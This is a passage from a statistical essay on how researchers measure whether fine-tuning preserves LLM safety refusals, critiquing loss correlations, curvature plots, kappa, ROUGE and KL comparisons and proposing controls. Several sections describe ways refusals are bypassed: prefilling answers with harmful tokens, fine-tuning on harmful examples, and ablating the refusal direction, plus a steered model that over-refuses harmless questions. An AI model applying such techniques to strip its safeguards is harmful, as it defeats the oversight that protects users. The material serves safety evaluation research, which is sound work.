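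For Qwen, the mean difference on harmful text is −1.15 nats. Bach and colleagues don't give the standard deviation of the differences, but if both models' losses had a standard deviation of 4 nats, *r* = 0.994 would imply a standard deviation of 4 × √(2 × 0.006) ≈ 0.44 nats for the differences. The limits of agreement would then be about −2.0 and −0.3, so nearly every harmful text would have become more likely after fine-tuning, even though the two models' losses are almost perfectly correlated.

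The average loss isn't a good measure of safety either. Judged by average loss on harmful text, the unsafe Llama-3.1 8B is close to the original and the repaired one is about 7 nats away from it. (The original's loss comes from a different part of the study, with the uncertain Llama label.)

### Outliers and groups of prompts

A few unusual texts can also produce a high correlation. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* shows this by simulating 19 pairs of unrelated values and adding one more pair. Pearson's *r* rises as the added pair moves away from the others, although the values in the other 19 are still unrelated.

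A single outlier probably did not produce the high correlation for the harmful prompts, because there are 330 of them. If 329 pairs of losses were unrelated and the last lay *k* standard deviations above the rest in both models, the correlation would be roughly *k*²/(329 + *k*²). It would reach 0.994 only if *k* were about 233, and no text has a loss that far above the rest.

Groups of prompts are a more realistic concern. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* also warns that pooling two groups that differ in both variables can create a correlation. HEx-PHI pools 11 categories of prohibited use, whose prompts may differ in length, wording and format. Suppose there were just two groups of equal size, with their average losses a distance *D* apart in both models. Within each group, let the losses have standard deviation *s* and correlation *ρ*. Then the pooled correlation is

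$$r = \frac{\rho s^2 + D^2/4}{s^2 + D^2/4}.$$

When *D* = 8*s*, *r* is 0.94 if there is no correlation inside the groups and 0.994 if the correlation inside each group is 0.9. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variation unexplained, while one of 0.994 leaves about 1%, so grouping can make fairly good agreement look nearly perfect. Grouping alone can't easily produce 0.994, because with no correlation inside the groups, they would have to be about 26 standard deviations apart.

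Bach and colleagues plot the individual losses for Qwen 2.5 7B but report no correlations within categories. With 30 prompts in each category, these would be easy to calculate and would help separate the effect of grouping from the effect of some prompts being easy or hard for any model.

### What the loss may be measuring

All of this assumes that the losses have something to do with answers. They may describe only the HEx-PHI instructions, since neither version of the study names any reference answers. For an instruction *u* followed by an answer *a*, the log-probability of the whole text has two parts:

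$$\log p(u, a) = \log p(u) + \log p(a \mid u)$$

The loss on the request measures how predictable the request is, and the loss on the answer measures how likely the model is to give that answer. Whether a model refuses depends only on the second. If the losses for harmful examples cover only the requests, a model could keep every one of those losses unchanged and still start complying with every request.

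The study gives conflicting clues about this. Bach and colleagues define *x* in the loss as an input sequence, but they call the results correlations between the models' "responses". In a table caption in the journal version, they interpret a higher loss as a lower probability of harmful responses. When they describe the repair, they write the loss as a comparison between a prediction *ŷ* and a target *y*, without saying what the target is. AdvBench pairs each harmful request with the opening of a compliant response, but they use those openings for their prefilling attack and don't mention them in connection with the correlations.

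The size of the losses offers another clue. A model that knew nothing and gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary's size. That gives a natural comparison, which the study doesn't make:

| Model | Vocabulary | Loss from uniform guessing | Original model, harmful text | Fine-tuned model, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 32,000 | 10.37 | 11.35 | 10.10 |
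| Llama 3 8B | about 128,000 | 11.76 | 8.54 | 8.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | about 152,000 | 11.93 | 13.11 | 11.96 |

Two of the three original models predicted the harmful text worse than uniform guessing would have, which can only happen if a model confidently predicts something else. Such a result would be very strange for ordinary English instructions, which these models handle well, as their losses of 1.8 to 3.8 on Alpaca and Dolly suggest.

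The losses are almost certainly averages per token, although Bach and colleagues' equation writes the loss as a sum over all the tokens in a text. If they were sums, the original model's loss of 1.95 on Dolly would mean a probability of about 14% for an entire human-written example, which isn't credible.

Long harmful answers don't explain an average loss of 8 to 13 nats well either. A model that is about to refuse would assign a very low probability to the first words of a compliant answer, but the rest of the answer is easier to predict from those words and should have a much lower loss. The average is easier to explain if the program scored only one or a few tokens.

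That could have happened by accident. Fine-tuning programs often compute the loss only on the answer. If such a program received HEx-PHI instructions with an empty answer, the only token left to score might be the marker that ends the answer. A chat model very rarely stops before writing anything, so this marker would have a tiny probability whether the model was about to refuse or comply. This is a guess that nothing in the study confirms, but it shows how a harmful prompt could produce a high loss in both models whether or not they would refuse it.

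Even if the losses come from full answers, averaging could hide a change in the opening, which matters most. Suppose a compliant answer has 200 tokens, and fine-tuning lowers the loss on each of the first five by 3 nats without changing the rest. The average loss falls by only 0.075 nats, but the opening becomes about 3 million times as likely.

### How much the curvature comparison can tell us

The curvature measurement was supposed to add something that single losses can't show, but StructDiff discards even more information than the correlation does. Suppose the fine-tuned model's surface were

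$$L_f = aL_o + b + p\lambda_1 + q\lambda_2,$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the positions along the two directions on the grid and *a* is any number except zero. Constants and straight slopes have no curvature, so the Laplacian of this surface is simply *a* times the original one. The absolute correlation is then 1 and StructDiff is 0%.

A negative *a* would invert the surface, putting ridges in place of valleys, but the plots don't show this. The correlation of the Laplacians would then be −1, and without the absolute value, the StructDiff formula would give 200%.

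The slopes *p* and *q* are a more practical concern. The grid is 0.02 wide, so with *p* = 100 the surface would rise by 2 nats from one edge to the other without changing StructDiff. The repair starts from the slope of the harmful loss, which determines which small weight changes raise that loss. A low StructDiff therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model has kept the part of the landscape the repair most directly depends on.

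There are also doubts about the slice itself. Bach and colleagues attribute the approximate right angle between its two directions to the huge number of weights, but that isn't enough. If the random factors were uniform between 0 and 1, the cosine of the angle would be about 0.75 and the directions would be only 41° apart, so the surface's two axes would represent similar changes to the weights. The main text also describes generating the two directions separately for each model. If they used each model's own gradient, the two surfaces don't compare the same changes to the weights.

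Both models process the same 32 examples and so share much of the sampling noise, which makes the small sample less of a problem. However, 32 harmful prompts amount to only about three per category. Numerical precision may also matter. Bach and colleagues ran all the computations in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If they also stored the losses in that format, rounding could change the numerator of the Laplacian by up to 0.25, which would distort the pattern wherever the surface is nearly flat.

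The benign surfaces also seem too high. For Llama 3 8B, their vertical axis starts at 6, but the original model's average loss on Alpaca was 1.82. Near the centre of the grid, the altered models are almost identical to the original, so their losses should also be close to 1.82. The plots may use a different text format or loss calculation.

The experiment can show only that two particular slices resemble each other more closely on one small set of harmful texts than on one small set of benign ones. Repeating it with many other slices would still cover very few of the billions of directions in which the weights can move.

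### The contrast with benign text

The best reply Bach and colleagues could make is that Pearson correlation has these same weaknesses on benign text. It is just as insensitive to a uniform shift on Dolly as on HEx-PHI, yet on Dolly it was near zero in several models. The statistic can evidently detect some kinds of change, and fine-tuning must have affected the two kinds of text differently.

This is a good argument against assuming that the high correlations were automatic. But it doesn't show that the difference is related to safety, because several other explanations remain.

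The simplest explanation is that the two columns describe different kinds of text. Dolly and Alpaca come with answers, but HEx-PHI doesn't, so the program may have scored answers where it had them and something else where it didn't. Training on Dolly changes how a model writes answers, so the correlations would probably be low on answers and higher on text that the training didn't target.

Formatting could also be responsible. If the original model's loss on a benign text included a large penalty for an unfamiliar layout or answer style, its losses might mostly reflect how large that penalty was for each text. Fine-tuning on Dolly would remove the penalty, and the old losses would then barely predict the new ones. The reported averages fit this explanation, although Bach and colleagues don't consider it:

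| Model | Fall in loss on Dolly | *r* on Dolly | Fall in loss on Alpaca | *r* on Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.550 | 0.74 | 0.510 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.93 | 0.056 | 2.38 | −0.055 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.51 | 0.014 | 2.49 | 0.067 |

The model whose losses fell least kept by far the highest correlations. A fall of 2.5 nats makes each token about 12 times as likely on average, which is a lot for one pass of training on ordinary instructions. It would be less surprising if a few formatting tokens accounted for much of the fall.

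The spread of the losses probably contributes too. Suppose fine-tuning adds random changes with a standard deviation of 0.44 nats to every text's loss. If the original losses have a standard deviation of 4, the correlation is 0.994. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5, it is 0.75. Benign losses start much closer to zero and may well vary less. A smaller spread alone can't explain a correlation of 0.014, but it makes the difference between the columns a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changed the losses on each kind of text.

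The extra datasets in the journal version don't settle the matter. For Qwen, the correlation on Dolly is 0.014 after LoRA and 0.526 after full fine-tuning, while on medical exam questions it is 0.862 after LoRA and 0.012 after full fine-tuning. If the correlation measured how far training had moved a model's behaviour on a topic, it's hard to see why the two methods would have opposite effects on these datasets. Bach and colleagues take the variability on benign text as confirmation that safety behaviour occupies a distinct region. But the statistic may instead depend heavily on details such as answer length and how the program formats the answers.

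### Checks that would settle it

A few additional measurements would resolve most of these doubts, and they need only the models and some fixed texts:

1. Publish the loss of each prompt under both models, together with the exact text and the tokens that counted toward the loss. Anyone could then look for outliers, calculate correlations within categories and find out why the harmful losses are so high.
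2. Report the mean shift and the limits of agreement alongside *r*. The concordance correlation coefficient is an alternative that falls when two lists differ in level or spread. In the example with the four openings, it is about 0.04 where Pearson's *r* is 1.
3. After each harmful prompt, measure the loss on a fixed refusal and on a fixed compliant answer, with separate figures for the first few tokens.
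4. Calculate *r* for a fine-tuned model that still refuses, such as one trained on math word problems, and compare it with a model that has stopped refusing. If both are around 0.99, the statistic can't distinguish them.

The third check is the most informative because refusing means giving one kind of answer instead of another. For each prompt, one can subtract the loss on the refusal from the loss on the compliant answer. If the two texts have the same length, a positive result means the model assigns the refusal a higher probability.

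Suppose the original model's refusal openings have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on the four prompts from the earlier example, and its compliant openings have losses of 2.2, 2.4, 2.6 and 3.0. If fine-tuning swaps the two lists, the compliant loss minus the refusal loss changes from +2 to −2 on every prompt, and the model becomes more likely to comply than refuse on all four. Yet the correlation between the original and fine-tuned losses is exactly 1 for both the refusal and the compliant openings.

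## Agreement produced by the prompts and by stock refusals

Two models can also agree because of the prompts, without sharing any mechanism. Some texts are hard for every language model to predict, and most aligned chat models refuse openly harmful requests. A program that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would agree with a well-aligned model on nearly all harmful prompts, even though it can't recognize harm. A similarity score therefore means little until we know how high it would be for models that don't share a safety mechanism.

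### How prompt difficulty produces a high correlation

Suppose that the loss of model *m* on text *x* is the sum of three parts:

$$L_m(x) = \mu_m + d(x) + e_m(x)$$

Here *μ_m* is the model's average loss, *d*(*x*) is how much harder or easier the text is for models in general, and *e_m*(*x*) is the part of the loss specific to this model on this text. To keep the algebra short, we assume the specific parts have the same variance in both models and are unrelated to each other and to difficulty.

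The averages drop out of a Pearson correlation. The two lists of losses then share only *d*, so their covariance is Var(*d*), while each list has a variance of Var(*d*) + Var(*e*). Dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\operatorname{Var}(d) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}.$$

If difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 nats and the specific part has a standard deviation of 0.2, *r* is 4/4.04, or about 0.99. Two models with nothing in common except which texts are hard for them would then have an *r* near the top of the range that Bach and colleagues report, 0.77 to 0.995.

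A fine-tuned model shares more than that with its original. If the specific parts have a correlation of *ρ*, the numerator becomes Var(*d*) + *ρ*Var(*e*). In the same example, *r* is 0.990 when *ρ* is 0, 0.995 when *ρ* is 0.5, and 1 when *ρ* is 1, so it differs by only 0.01 between models with unrelated quirks and models with identical ones.

Separating difficulty from the rest takes more than two models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) scores 1,018 models on 10,000 short texts, then subtracts each model's average and each text's average across all the models, which leaves an estimate of the specific part. This procedure fails with only two models because each text's average is then halfway between the two models' scores. One model's remainder is therefore exactly minus the other's, and the two sets of remainders have a correlation of −1 whatever the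 models are like.

A researcher with only two models can still measure the variance of the difference between their losses. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels out difficulty, so a mix of easy and hard prompts can't inflate this variance the way it inflates *r*. If the losses are totals for whole texts, and the texts resemble what the models would write, the variance is about twice the KL divergence between the models. By this measure, on texts averaging 972 bytes, an apparent re-upload of the pretrained Llama 3 8B was 0.003 nats from that model, and a medical fine-tune was about 139 nats away. An aligned model wouldn't write harmful answers, so the link to KL divergence is weaker on a safety test, but the variance is still worth reporting.

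### Adjusting for chance and for difficulty

The same problem arises when researchers compare answers instead of losses. Take two models that each answer 90% of a test's questions correctly and whose mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree 82% of the time about nothing in particular. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an earlier measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

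$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the observed agreement and *c*_exp is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The agreement measure CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses each model's probabilities. Its observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its probabilities. If one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and the other splits it 51 to 49, their top choices differ, but CAPA gives them almost the same score as it would if their probabilities were identical.

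CAPA similarity predicts how a model will mark another model's answers, even after controlling for accuracy. Goel and colleagues had 9 models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 questions, and each judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. With the accuracy of the judged models held constant, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

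However, a chance-adjusted score near zero may only mean that the questions could not reveal what the models have in common. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 0.8 on every question. Its observed agreement with an exact copy of itself is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The expected agreement is also 0.68, so CAPA is 0.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, object that an adjustment for accuracy still treats all questions as equally hard. Two models that both succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones will agree more than their accuracies predict, even if they are otherwise independent. Jo and colleagues therefore fitted a model from educational testing, in which the probability that model *j* gets question *i* right is

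$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here *θ_j* is the model's ability, *d_i* is how easy the question is, and *a_i* is how strongly ability matters for it. Φ converts its input to a probability. They subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and correlated the differences.

Jo and colleagues measured agreement among 72 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and among 451 mostly open-weight models on 11,994 harder ones. When they ignored question difficulty, both CAPA's approach and another earlier one made the models seem to agree far more than expected. Accounting for difficulty shrank these correlations substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

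A second experiment shows why this result doesn't establish that the models were independent. Jo and colleagues trained 57 classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which learn in very similar ways. When the researchers estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the correlation between them almost disappeared, because the calculation treated their shared tendencies as properties of the questions. The correlation returned when the researchers added other kinds of classifiers. Similarly, OpenAI's language models looked unrelated until the comparison included other developers' models.

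A researcher may try to remove prompt difficulty from a comparison of refusals by subtracting the average across a panel of models. If the panel consists of Llama chat models and their fine-tuned versions, that average will include whatever Llama's alignment training taught them all, and subtracting it would remove part of the safety behaviour the researcher is looking for. The panel therefore needs models from several families. Even with such a panel, a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can attribute any pattern of agreement to the questions, as Jo and colleagues prove, so the researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as difficulty.

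### Close relatives and unrelated models

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested whether models can report on their own word probabilities better than a similar model could, and found no evidence that they can. They first had to measure how similar the models were, and their method for doing so is a good template for a safety comparison.

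They gave 21 open-weight models pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a small detail. For each pair and each model they calculated

$$\Delta = \log p(S_1) - \log p(S_2),$$

and then correlated these differences between models. Most of the words in a pair are the same, so a rare name or an odd topic affects both probabilities and largely cancels. Song and colleagues started with 1,048 pairs and kept the 294 on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest, since a pair that every model gets right can't tell them apart.

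The model pairs were of four kinds: versions of the same OLMo model trained with different random seeds, a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version, models from the same family, and unrelated models. Every group had a significantly lower correlation than a model has with itself, except the seed variants (*p* = 0.27). A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the seed variants were equivalent, but the measure was sensitive enough to detect instruction tuning.

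In a second experiment, the models chose between two endings for a sentence. One sentence says that Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love and proposing, and the choices are "marriage" and "fielder". Any competent model will prefer "marriage". Song and colleagues expected the models to tend to agree on ordinary text like this because they tend to choose the right answer, so they added nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no right answer.

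A request for bomb-making instructions resembles the Van Gogh sentence, because nearly every aligned model will respond to it the same way. Chat models differ on borderline requests, so these would reveal more about whether fine-tuning has changed a particular model's judgement. Klabunde and colleagues similarly note that classifiers tend to differ more on inputs unlike their training data. But a researcher who keeps only the contested prompts should also report the refusal rate on the full set, because the filtered results alone will exaggerate how much behaviour changed overall.

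### When two models refuse most of the same prompts

Refusals allow a simple version of the chance correction. Suppose that a researcher gives 100 harmful prompts to an original model and its fine-tuned version, with these invented results:

| | Fine-tuned model refuses | Fine-tuned model complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model refuses | 77 | 21 | 98 |
| Original model complies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
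| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The models make the same decision on 78 prompts, which sounds fairly reassuring. But if their decisions were unrelated, they would both refuse 0.98 × 0.78 = 76.4% of the time and both comply 0.02 × 0.22 = 0.4% of the time. The expected agreement is therefore 76.9%, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.780 - 0.769}{1 - 0.769} \approx 0.05.$$

This statistic is Cohen's kappa, which researchers often use to compare two people's labels for the same items. Here it is barely above 0. The program that refuses everything would agree with the original model on 98 of the 100 prompts, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

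Kappa can also depend heavily on a single prompt when nearly all the answers fall into one category. The original model complied with only two prompts, so the fine-tuned model could have matched it on at most two compliant answers. Given the two refusal rates, kappa can only be −0.04, 0.05 or 0.13, depending on whether both models complied with none, one or two of the same prompts. One prompt can therefore move kappa from worse than chance to slightly better. The low kappa shows that 78% agreement isn't evidence of a shared mechanism, but the low kappa isn't evidence against one.

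McNemar's test answers the question that a developer is more likely to ask, which is whether the fine-tuned model has become less safe. It uses only the flips, the prompts on which the two models make different decisions. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. There are 22 flips in the table, and 21 of them go from refusal to compliance. The probability of a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, is

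$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{22}{0} + \binom{22}{1}}{2^{22}} = \frac{46}{4{,}194{,}304} \approx 0.00001.$$

So chance is a very poor explanation for the change. This exact form of the test suits small numbers of flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses it to compare detectors of AI-written text when there are fewer than 25 disagreements, and uses an approximation otherwise.

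Prompts on which both models agree don't affect the test's result. In a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of an old method's errors and introduces one, and the test uses only those nine of the 20 cases. This is useful for safety tests, which are easy to pad with prompts that any aligned model refuses. Adding 900 such prompts to the table would raise agreement from 78% to 97.8% and kappa only to 0.08, and would leave the *p*-value unchanged.

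*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test for checking whether a modified model has lost accuracy, which suits a developer worried only about lost refusals. It also warns that flips often occur even when nobody has modified the model, so the number of flips alone is a poor measure of damage. McNemar's test allows for this as long as the accidental flips go equally in both directions.

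The test can also miss a real change. Suppose the 22 flips had split evenly, with 11 prompts newly refused and 11 newly answered. Agreement would still be 78%, but the test would give *p* = 1 because the overall refusal rate would be unchanged. A developer would still want to know that the fine-tuned model now answers 11 harmful requests that the original refused. The table is more informative than any statistic calculated from it, and it takes up little space.

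### Similar words and different decisions

Some comparisons skip the labels and measure how similar the two models' answers are as text. The ROUGE family of measures counts overlapping words or phrases. Its simplest form, ROUGE-1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Another approach uses an embedding model to turn each text into a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

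Refusals are difficult for both methods because models phrase so many of them alike. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) could identify refusals by searching for a short list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for declining harmful requests. It classified 70% as appeals to ethics and 23% as bare refusals with no reason given. Some of the older models often used something close to a template.

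If both models answer "I can't help with that", their ROUGE-1 score is 1, even if they were answering different prompts. The average similarity across a set of harmful prompts may therefore mostly reflect how often the models use this stock phrase.

Word overlap can also get the decision backwards. Suppose that a user asks how to forge a signature and the original model answers "I can't help you forge a signature." Here are two invented answers from fine-tuned models:

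| Fine-tuned model's answer | Decision | Shared words | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can help you forge a signature." | Complies | 6 of 7 | 0.86 |
| "Sorry, that would be fraud." | Refuses | None | 0 |

The first answer scores 0.86 even though it reverses the original decision, while the second keeps the decision and scores 0. (Some ROUGE programs split "can't" into "can" and "t", which raises the first score to 0.93.) If the first model went on to give instructions, the extra length would lower its score, but extra length lowers the scores of refusals too. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to different kinds of refusal, gives "I can't answer that" as an example of a direct refusal. Its example of an explained refusal has 14 words and begins "I cannot assist with that because". The two refusals share only "I" and "that", so their ROUGE-1 score is 0.22.

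Embeddings deal better with synonyms, but they respond to the topic as well as the decision. Imagine an embedding with just two numbers, the first for how much a text is about forgery and the second for whether it refuses. An explained refusal might be (3, 1), a compliant answer (3, −1) and a bare refusal (0, 1). The cosines are then:

| Comparison | Same decision? | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal and compliant answer | No | 0.80 |
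| Explained refusal and bare refusal | Yes | 0.32 |
| Bare refusals of two unrelated requests | Yes | 1.00 |

A fine-tuned model that started helping forgers would score as more similar to the original than one that still refused but stopped explaining why. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and how much weight they give to the topic depends on the embedding model. A researcher can check this by scoring answers whose labels are already known. It is safer to label each answer as a refusal or compliance first, and then use text similarity to study how the wording changed on prompts that both models refuse.

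### Control comparisons

The easiest control requires no additional model. The evaluator pairs each of the original model's answers with the fine-tuned model's answer to a different, randomly chosen harmful prompt, then recalculates the average similarity. If it is almost as high as for the correctly matched answers, stock wording accounts for most of the score.

Controls are just as useful for comparing internal states. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) tests whether a model declines dangerous questions and questions it can't answer in the same way internally. Its prompts come in 213 matched sets of four and share templates, which could make the model's internal states similar across prompts for reasons unrelated to refusal. So the paper also compares matched control prompts, and at every layer these are more similar to each other than the two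 kinds of refusal are. It concludes that the templates don't explain its findings. The result also means that the raw similarity between the refusals, however high, could not have supported a shared mechanism, and the paper compares the directions associated with refusal instead.

The next control should be an aligned chat model from another family, given the same prompts. Its pretraining and alignment are separate, so its similarity to the original model shows how much agreement comes from the prompts and stock refusals. If a fine-tuned Llama model resembles the original Llama only slightly more than Qwen does, that is weak evidence that Llama's particular safety mechanism survived. Losses are hard to compare between models that split text into tokens differently. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* avoids this problem by using totals for whole texts and dividing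 by their length in bytes when a rate is needed.

Researchers can also reword the prompts. In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) search for changes, such as a synonym or a typo, that leave one model's output almost the same, then test whether a second model's prediction also stays the same. This doesn't measure agreement, because two models can disagree about every sentence even if the synonyms change neither model's prediction. In a safety test, the researcher would look for rewordings that the original model still refuses. If the fine-tuned model refuses the first version but answers the reworded one, the two models differ in a way that the first version didn't show. But a fine-tuned model that complies with both versions would also pass, because its behavior doesn't change, so researchers still need to count refusals.

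The most important control is a copy of the original model with its refusals removed. Researchers can make one by finding the direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to safety refusals and removing it as the model runs. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* did this to Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using test sets of 47 harmful prompts and 47 benign ones. The models then refused almost none of the harmful prompts in the safety sets, but they still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts in other categories. Researchers should therefore confirm that the control complies with the prompts they plan to use.

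Its score gives the fine-tuned model's score a reference point. If *s* is the similarity between the original and fine-tuned models, and *c* is the similarity between the original and the copy without refusals, one can calculate

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c},$$

which has the same form as kappa, with a measured baseline in place of chance agreement. A loss correlation of 0.994 would come out as 0.99 if the control's correlation were 0.5, but as only 0.4 if it were 0.99. When the control is that close to 1, small errors in either number change the result a great deal, and the better conclusion is that the measure can't detect missing refusals. A fine-tuned model can also score below the control and still refuse, because ordinary training changes many things that deleting one direction leaves alone.

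The opposite control is a model that refuses too much. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* added the refusal direction to a model's internal states while it answered 100 harmless instructions. When asked about the health benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying the information could be dangerous. Such a model would probably agree with the original on almost every harmful prompt, so the comparison needs harmless prompts as well.

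## Comparing next-token probabilities

A researcher with access to both models' weights can compare the probabilities they assign to every token in the vocabulary. This comparison can sometimes show that a model is becoming more likely to comply while it still refuses. It uses more information than a refusal label, which depends only on the text the model writes, or a loss, which depends only on the probability of one token at each step.

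The researcher gives both models the same prompt and the same answer, and records each model's next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. This is called teacher forcing. If each model wrote its own answer, the two answers would soon differ, and the models would make every later prediction from different contexts.

Let *p_t*(*v*) be the probability that the original model gives to token *v* at position *t*, and *q_t*(*v*) the fine-tuned model's probability for the same token. The two most common measures of the difference are

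$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{TV}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|p_t(v) - q_t(v)\right|.$$

Here is an invented example for the first token of an answer to a harmful request. Most refusals start with "I", and "Sure" usually starts a compliant answer:

| | "I" | "Sure" | Everything else | KL from the original | Total variation | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
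| Original model | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | | "I" |
| Fine-tuned model R | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.40 | "I" |
| Fine-tuned model S | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.50 | "Sure" |

For model S, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.55) = 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 nats. The total variation distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If both models always pick their most likely token, model R still begins with "I" and only model S switches to "Sure". If they sample from their probabilities, model R also begins with "Sure" 45% of the time.

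Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of tokens. The combined probability of all the tokens that could begin a compliant answer therefore can't rise by more than the total variation. KL has no upper limit, and it depends on which model comes first. Swapping the original model and model S raises it from 0.61 to 0.99. Papers use both orders, so a KL value is hard to interpret unless the reader knows the order.

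### Safety in the first few tokens

Some of the researchers who showed in 2023 that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals later studied where in an answer the safety behaviour lies. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared aligned Llama-2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 HEx-PHI instructions, then measured the KL divergence between the aligned and pretrained models' next-token distributions at every position in those answers.

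The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a similar curve for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from about 1.8 nats at the start to about 0.5 later. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model predicts its continuation much as the pretrained model does. Qi, Panda and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

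Two other results in the paper fit this description. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". So even a model with no safety training mostly keeps refusing once its answer starts with a refusal. The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful answer on its own, but it did so in 42.1% of cases when the researchers started its answer with five tokens of a harmful one, and in 57.0% when they used forty.

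Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that nothing in ordinary alignment training extends its effect beyond the first few tokens of an answer. People who write example answers don't begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a more mathematical explanation. It argues that training gradients are small late in an answer because the preceding text largely determines the next token there. The learning signal then concentrates on the tokens that start the refusal.

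### How fine-tuning changes the opening

The same team then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They had the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI instructions and measured its KL divergence from the original model at each token position in those answers. The divergence grew fastest in the first few tokens. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

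For benign fine-tuning, Qi, Panda and colleagues report the size of the training gradients at each position instead of the KL divergence, and these were also largest at the first tokens. Their explanation is that an aligned model gives high probability to opening an ordinary answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually go straight to the answer. Training therefore makes large corrections at the opening, which may disturb the refusal openings as a side effect. Harmful compliance reached 22.1% after ten updates on dialogue summaries and 25.5% after more than 600, so most of the damage occurred in the first ten updates.

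They tested the idea with a training objective that protects the opening. It multiplies each token's usual gradient by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t}},$$

where Δ_t is the log-probability of the training token under the original model minus its log-probability under the model in training. At first the two models are identical and *w_t* is 1. As training makes the token more likely, Δ_t becomes negative and the weight shrinks, faster for a larger *β_t*. Qi, Panda and colleagues set *β* to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token is *e*² (about 7.4) times as likely as before, its gradient falls to 4% of normal at the third position but only to 90% at the tenth.

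They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, a standard technique called warmup. Their appendix separates the two changes, with these rates of harmful compliance for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Training data | Ordinary training | Warmup only | Protected opening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Dialogue summaries (Samsum) | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
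| Database queries (SQL Create Context) | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

Qi, Panda and colleagues conclude that the improvement comes mostly from the new objective, which protects the opening tokens. That's true for the harmful examples, where warmup alone did nothing, but not for the dialogue summaries, where warmup alone removed nearly all the harm and the objective alone removed almost none. With the database queries, either change was enough. For benign fine-tuning, this experiment is good evidence that the first few large updates do the damage, but much weaker evidence that they do it through the first few tokens.

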